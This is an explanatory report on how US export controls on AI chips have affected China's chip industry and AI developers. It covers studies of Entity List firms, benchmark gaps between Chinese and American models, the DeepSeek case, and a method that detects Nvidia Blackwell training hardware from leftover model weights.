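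The H20 period is a poor test of a fully open market, though. The H20 had less than a fifth of the arithmetic speed of Huawei's 910C, so companies that wanted to train models had a good reason to buy from Huawei even while Nvidia was selling the H20. Buyers also knew that the US government had already tightened the rules once and might do so again. The evidence suggests that banning the H20 added little to Huawei's growth up to 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the H100 ban, because Chinese companies have not been able to buy H100s freely at any time since Huawei began selling AI chips in large numbers.

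By a rough estimate, the bans would still have reduced China's computing power in 2026 even if every Chinese AI chip made that year existed only because of them. Without the bans, China might have bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, 2.21 million H100-equivalents more than it did. On the assumptions used earlier, smuggling and renting replaced about 900,000 of these. The Chinese chips would add just 1.1 million, leaving China about 200,000 short.

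### What studies of companies have found

Economists have tested how Chinese companies respond to American export controls, but mostly with older or narrower controls than the AI chip rules. Many economists study companies that BIS added to the Entity List. They usually compare changes in affected companies with changes in similar, unaffected ones over the same period. If listed companies' revenue grows by 5 per cent and the comparison group's by 15 per cent, the estimated effect is a 10-percentage-point reduction in revenue growth.

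The best-known study is *Securing Technological Leadership?* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. They matched Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two similar lists to a database of which companies supply which, then compared suppliers and customers from three years before a listing to three years after.

American suppliers lost business, as intended, and found no extra buyers at home or in friendly countries to make up for it. After one of their Chinese customers was put on an export-control list, they formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships with Chinese customers, including unlisted ones. Their shares fell by an average of 2.5 per cent more than expected from market movements, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value, and their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent.

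The listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers to replace the ones they lost, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American companies that already sold to them also earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied to the United States. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies for years, until the Dutch government also restricted those sales. The database records that two companies do business, but not whether the new supplier's product is as good, so a company that replaced an American chip with a Chinese one half as fast would still have the same number of suppliers.

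Investors seem to expect Chinese suppliers to profit from replacing American ones. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that when a Chinese company went on the Entity List, its Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48 per cent relative to what market movements would predict, while its American suppliers' shares fell 2.93 per cent.

### Research and patents

The clearest evidence that controls can increase Chinese research comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The government first proposed to control 77 categories of product, then dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

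The rule cut the affected companies' imports of controlled products from the United States by 89.5 per cent of their earlier average, and from the whole world by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign sellers did not make up the loss. Over the same period, the companies' research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers filed several times as many patents related to the controlled products as before. Companies can therefore go without a product for years while they and their suppliers do more research on replacing it. But a patent does not prove that anyone can make the product cheaply or in large numbers.

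Studies disagree about whether Chinese companies do more research after the US puts them on its Entity List. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that being put on the list raised research spending relative to company size by 16.58 per cent in the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also found more research and more patents among companies on the Chinese stock market. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies on the Entity List with similar companies not on it from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending.

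By contrast, the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that, among Chinese companies that file patents regularly, listing reduced applications by 9.9 per cent, or 14 per cent after adjusting for quality. The whole fall came from companies that had worked with American inventors. The study also found that patents rose modestly in fields whose technology the restricted fields use, and fell in fields that depend on the restricted ones.

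This helps to explain the disagreement. Companies that lose access to American technology may do worse, while those that can supply a substitute gain. A ban on AI chips hurts Chinese buyers such as Tencent and helps Chinese sellers such as Cambricon. Huawei gains customers who cannot get Nvidia's chips, but American rules also deny it the factories and memory it needs to serve them.

Being on the list itself seems to do companies serious damage. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 listed companies and estimated that listing cut revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. Revenue fell soonest at electronics and computer companies. The companies did not become noticeably more likely to fail, though the study included only those that kept reporting for at least three years. The estimates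 may exaggerate the damage to the industry as a whole, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether listed companies moved business to new, unlisted affiliates.

### Banning chips and banning machines

The US ban on selling finished AI chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but US controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many chips they can make. Their output depends on their orders or their capacity, whichever is smaller.

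Suppose Chinese chipmakers would have orders for 800,000 chips a year if Nvidia could sell freely, and for 2.5 million if it could not. Suppose also that their factories could make 2 million with foreign machines and memory, but only 500,000 without. All four numbers are invented. Chinese output would then be:

| | Machines and memory on sale | Machines and memory restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI chips on sale | 800,000 | 500,000 |
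| Foreign AI chips banned | 2 million | 500,000 |

The chip ban more than doubles China's chip output if China can buy the machines and memory it needs, and has no effect if it cannot. Khan and Flynn warned about the first outcome. China's actual situation is somewhere between the two columns, because SMIC still buys many foreign machines and Huawei has been using up its stock of Korean memory, but neither can get all it needs.

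Trade data suggest that the controls on chipmaking machines leaked for a time. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares monthly exports to China before and after American measures against particular products in the chip supply chain. American chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Chinese factories may have bought more machines to make replacements for the missing chips, or turned to other suppliers for machines that American companies could no longer sell them. Some may also have stocked up before other governments imposed their own controls. Part of Singapore's increase probably came from American toolmakers, which have moved production there.

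For chips in general, Chinese companies do not necessarily gain the most when American companies lose sales. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants fewer export controls, modelled a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. It estimated that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, of which mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain most of the rest. For AI chips the Chinese share would be larger, because American rules also stop TSMC and other foreign companies from supplying China with the best ones.

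The chip ban will do more to raise Chinese output as the shortage of parts eases. If CXMT learns to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reliably and SMIC gets enough machines, foreign or Chinese, Chinese firms could make an extra chip for each one the ban stops Nvidia from selling. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the limit on production until at least 2029.

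## Have the rules changed what Chinese developers can build?

The rules have probably delayed the best Chinese AI models and made them smaller, but these models have usually stayed within a year of the best American ones. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, according to Epoch AI's figures for where chips have ended up, but most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind.

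### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Researchers test models' abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing bugs in a program. They express the gap between American and Chinese models as the number of months since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now.

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main tester of AI models, evaluated V4 Pro, the largest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

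CAISI borrowed its method from the marking of exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI estimated the capability of 35 models and the difficulty of tasks from 16 benchmarks on a scale where a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. It gave five subjects equal weight and drew a trend line through each country's best models. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better, and it would solve 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

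The gap depended heavily on the test:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics contest) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
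| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek had published results on benchmarks it chose, which put V4 Pro about level with American models only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. Two of them, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use private questions, and V4 Pro did far worse than GPT-5.5 on both. V4 Pro may compare better on public benchmarks because developers trained on the problems, or because those tests are too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

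Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. It found that by this measure every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The comparison only covers models up to December 2025.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that estimates disagree partly because they convert scores into months differently. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind the January model and four months behind the June one. A straight line between the two American scores passes 105 in mid-March, which gives a lag of six and a half months. CAISI uses fitted lines like this.

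The sources also disagree about the trend. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures may not describe the same tests. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The best of these models were Chinese, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's trend lines show the gap widening, but an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady.

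The gap between Chinese and American models looked smallest in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the best American ones at front-end coding, such as designing web pages, in tests by Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", summarised in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

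Other tests of Kimi K3 gave different results. When British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to CAISI. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that months "are denser now", meaning that models improve more in six months than they used to. A steady gap in months can therefore mean a growing gap in ability.

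By late November, American models had pulled further ahead. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method a few weeks earlier, so these scores are hard to compare with those from the summer. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI (also called Zhipu), was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, an older model than Fable 5.2.

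### The DeepSeek case

People on both sides of the argument about chip rules cite DeepSeek. Its V3 model of December 2024 and R1 model of January 2025 came close to the best American models. Both relied on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek could still release V3 more than a year after those sales ended because a company can keep training on chips it already owns.

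DeepSeek became famous for a training cost of about $5.6 million. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek counted 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, about two months on 2,048 chips, and priced each hour at $2, a typical rent. It said the total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Buying 2,048 chips at $27,000 each, the planned Chinese price of an H200, would cost about $55 million. The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of one successful attempt and is not comparable to an American company's whole budget.

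DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the bans on chip shipments were the company's problem. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said, in a remark quoted in IFP's *The H20 Problem*.

The development of his next models partly supports his claim. DeepSeek had to delay the release of one of them after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was using several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips. Smugglers had installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for inspectors to leave, then dismantled the machines and shipped them to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

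An American official made a similar claim two months before V4 came out. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), he said that DeepSeek had trained it on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the company would remove the technical signs of this. He would not say how the government knew.

Huawei seems to have a larger role in running V4 for users than in training it. *The Co-Design*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, describes V4 as designed from the start for a Huawei chip, but it relies on a Chinese summary of a SemiAnalysis article. This division of labour is plausible. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training,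 in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of text.

Opponents of the rules say DeepSeek matched American models at low cost with chips the rules allowed, and got forbidden chips when it needed them. Supporters reply that the H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, so DeepSeek's success shows a flaw in the 2022 rule, which the 2023 rule fixed. They can also point to the founder's complaint, the failed attempt with Huawei's chips, and V4 Pro's eight-month lag. V3 and R1 are good evidence that a skilled team can do a lot with about 2,000 good chips, but since DeepSeek had those chips, its success is weak evidence about the effects of a shortage.

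### Traces of Blackwell chips

Outsiders used to depend on developers to disclose what hardware they used, and developers often disclosed nothing. There is no indication of which chips trained more than 40 per cent of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to the company's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a way to get some of this information from the models themselves.

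Before training starts, software fills a model's weights, or parameters, with random-looking numbers in a sequence fixed by a starting number called the seed. The chip splits this job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers determines where each number goes. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training then overwrites most of the numbers, but some survive, for example in the weights for symbols that never appeared in the training text.

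So an analyst who finds both the seed and the pattern learns how many processing units the chip had. Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, have 132 units, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*.

DePue found Blackwell patterns in six models that four Chinese developers had released since April:

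| Developer | Model | Pattern matches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M3 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 |

Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper chips. DePue also ran the software on real hardware. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights bit for bit, and an H100 could not. For V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 did not, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). This fits DeepSeek's account of V3 but doesn't confirm it, because the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same pattern.

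The evidence that Blackwells created these starting weights is very strong. DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). He searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, so some would match by luck. His statistical model predicts that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, and the six matches he found were between 49 and 1,385 above it.

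AMD's MI300X can leave the same pattern if someone switches off half of its 304 units, or slightly more. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the others. Using the MI300X would change little anyway, since it is also an American chip that China cannot freely buy.

It is less certain that Blackwells did the rest of the training. The Unemployment Labs report says its finding "supports, without proving" this, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). A company could create the weights on one machine and train on another, though it has little reason to. It is also impossible to tell from the weights where the chips were or who owned them. The developers may have rented them abroad, so the finding does not show that anyone broke export law, as Mahadik (2026) points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips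 are showing up in Chinese AI models*.

DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed his results, but he did not name them. The public code came with data for five sets of weights, and by mid-November no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

Soha also reports that the newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper chips, not Blackwell. In all, recent models from nine developers carry marks of one of these two generations of Nvidia hardware. Leading Chinese developers therefore still depended on American designs for training in 2026, four years after the first rule. One exception is Meituan, a food-delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips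 that it developed itself.

The five largest training runs used few chips. Unemployment Labs estimated that they took about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro, though its researchers have little confidence in these figures. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per cent of what ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting or smuggling alone could easily have supplied them.

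### How developers with fewer chips keep up

These small numbers also help explain why a country with far less computing power can stay close. A final training run uses a few thousand chips for two or three months. China's total computing power matters more for the experiments before the run and for serving users afterward.

Developers have also learned to get more from each operation. Epoch AI's index lists estimates of the arithmetic that went into training some models:

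| Model | Country | Date | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | China | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 137 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
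| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145 |

The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. V3 scored 11 points more than GPT-4 and was trained with about a sixth as much computation. Kimi K2 Thinking came within 5 points of GPT-5 with perhaps a sixteenth of the computation used for GPT-5. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

One common technique is to build a model out of many parts and use only a few for each word. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, so it needs less than a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of its size, though just as much memory. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 rules Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards compressing models and running them efficiently. The timing suggests the rules contributed, but efficient models became more attractive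 everywhere in those years.

American companies use such techniques too, so efficiency alone would not close a gap. Chinese developers also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This lets them skip some of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

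Much of the rest is free, because researchers publish their methods and American companies have released open-weight models and software that Chinese developers use widely, as Jin and colleagues also found. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, lets a chip serve two to four times as many requests without making users wait longer.

Another reason following takes less computing power than leading is that the follower knows which ideas worked. Suppose that the computing power needed to reach a given level halves every eight months. A developer eight months behind then needs only half of what the leader used, even before counting the leader's failed experiments. But that offsets only a twofold disadvantage, and the United States has a sevenfold advantage. Distillation, published research and the small size of a single training run would have to make up the rest.

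### Where the shortage shows

Training runs are the clearest sign of whether the rules have limited what Chinese developers can build. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking took about as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 had ten months earlier, while xAI, the company behind Grok 4, was already training with about a hundred times as much. Chinese runs seem to have grown only when Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. If 4,500 of them trained Kimi K3 for two to three months at a third of their peak speed, about the rate that Epoch AI's estimate implies for DeepSeek's V3, the run took between 1.9 and 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, five to seven times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking.

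According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese technology companies repeatedly name the shortage of AI chips as the greatest obstacle to developing and deploying AI. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about as much computing power abroad in total as Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

The effect on releases became visible in November 2026, when Z.AI launched GLM-5.4 instead of GLM-5.5, the model with about 3 trillion parameters it had planned for that month. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model a quarter of the size of GLM-5.5. Z.AI says a new design lets the smaller model match ones with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. A source told The Business Times that the new rule on renting could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was too recent to have caused the original delay, which the source blamed partly on better defences against distillation.

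Moonshot is more exposed, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. It expects that losing all foreign access would lengthen the interval between major releases from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the worst of them assumes that BIS enforces the rule completely.

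Tencent has also said it will train more slowly. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, told his staff on 20 November that the company would speed up its move to Huawei's and Alibaba's chips, according to 이.

Outsiders have more trouble seeing when a company runs fewer experiments. A company with 6,000 Blackwells that puts 4,500 of them on a final training run has 1,500 left for experiments and serving customers until the run ends. If it doesn't have enough chips for all three, it has to postpone the training run, some experiments or some of its service to customers.

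Large models make serving customers harder still. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just storing one copy fills the memory of 20 of Huawei's larger Ascend 950DT chips, while GLM-5.4 needs six. A shortage of chips is a reason to publish smaller models, or to let other companies run the large ones. It can also force a company to turn customers away. In February 2025, after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped selling credit to business customers for almost three weeks because its servers were full.

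### Did the rules fail or work?

People who think the rules failed point out that after four years of restrictions, the best Chinese models are months rather than years behind American ones, and that one of them briefly led an important ranking in July. The rules may also have had drawbacks for the United States. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers' use of open language-model projects rose much more than American developers' around the dates of major US measures. They argue that the restrictions are associated with a more open and resilient Chinese AI industry.

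Those who think the rules worked reply that the gap would be smaller without them. IFP argues that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to the best American chips. The evidence on V4 and Kimi K3 partly supports this view, since companies would be unlikely to pay for Blackwells abroad, or buy them from smugglers, if cheaper domestic chips were good enough. But it also shows that the rules did not keep Blackwells from the companies that most wanted them.

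The seven-month gap doesn't show whether the rules have changed what Chinese developers can build. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rule, so there is no earlier gap to compare it with. The rules may have had no effect, or they may have kept China from catching up.

The rule of November 2026 offers a better test because it affects some developers much more than others. The consultant Paul Triolo told Lin that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. If chips are the main constraint, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind than Zhipu and DeepSeek in 2027. If all four slow down equally, the cause is probably something else, most likely that American companies have made distillation harder at the same time. DeepSeek staff have estimated that a complete end to distillation would by itself widen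 the gap to nine months, from between three and six, according to 이.

Chan told Lin that the kind of release being delayed might show which of the two causes is responsible. Blocking distillation mostly affects post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, so it delays the smaller updates between flagship models. Losing foreign computing power affects pre-training, so it delays the flagships themselves. A company that keeps publishing updates on time but has no new flagship is probably short of chips.

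Beijing could provide another test by admitting the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If Chinese developers then started larger training runs and released models faster, the shortage must have been holding them back. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether domestic chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. DePue's method could help outsiders check such claims, though developers who know about it can overwrite the leftover numbers before they publish a model.
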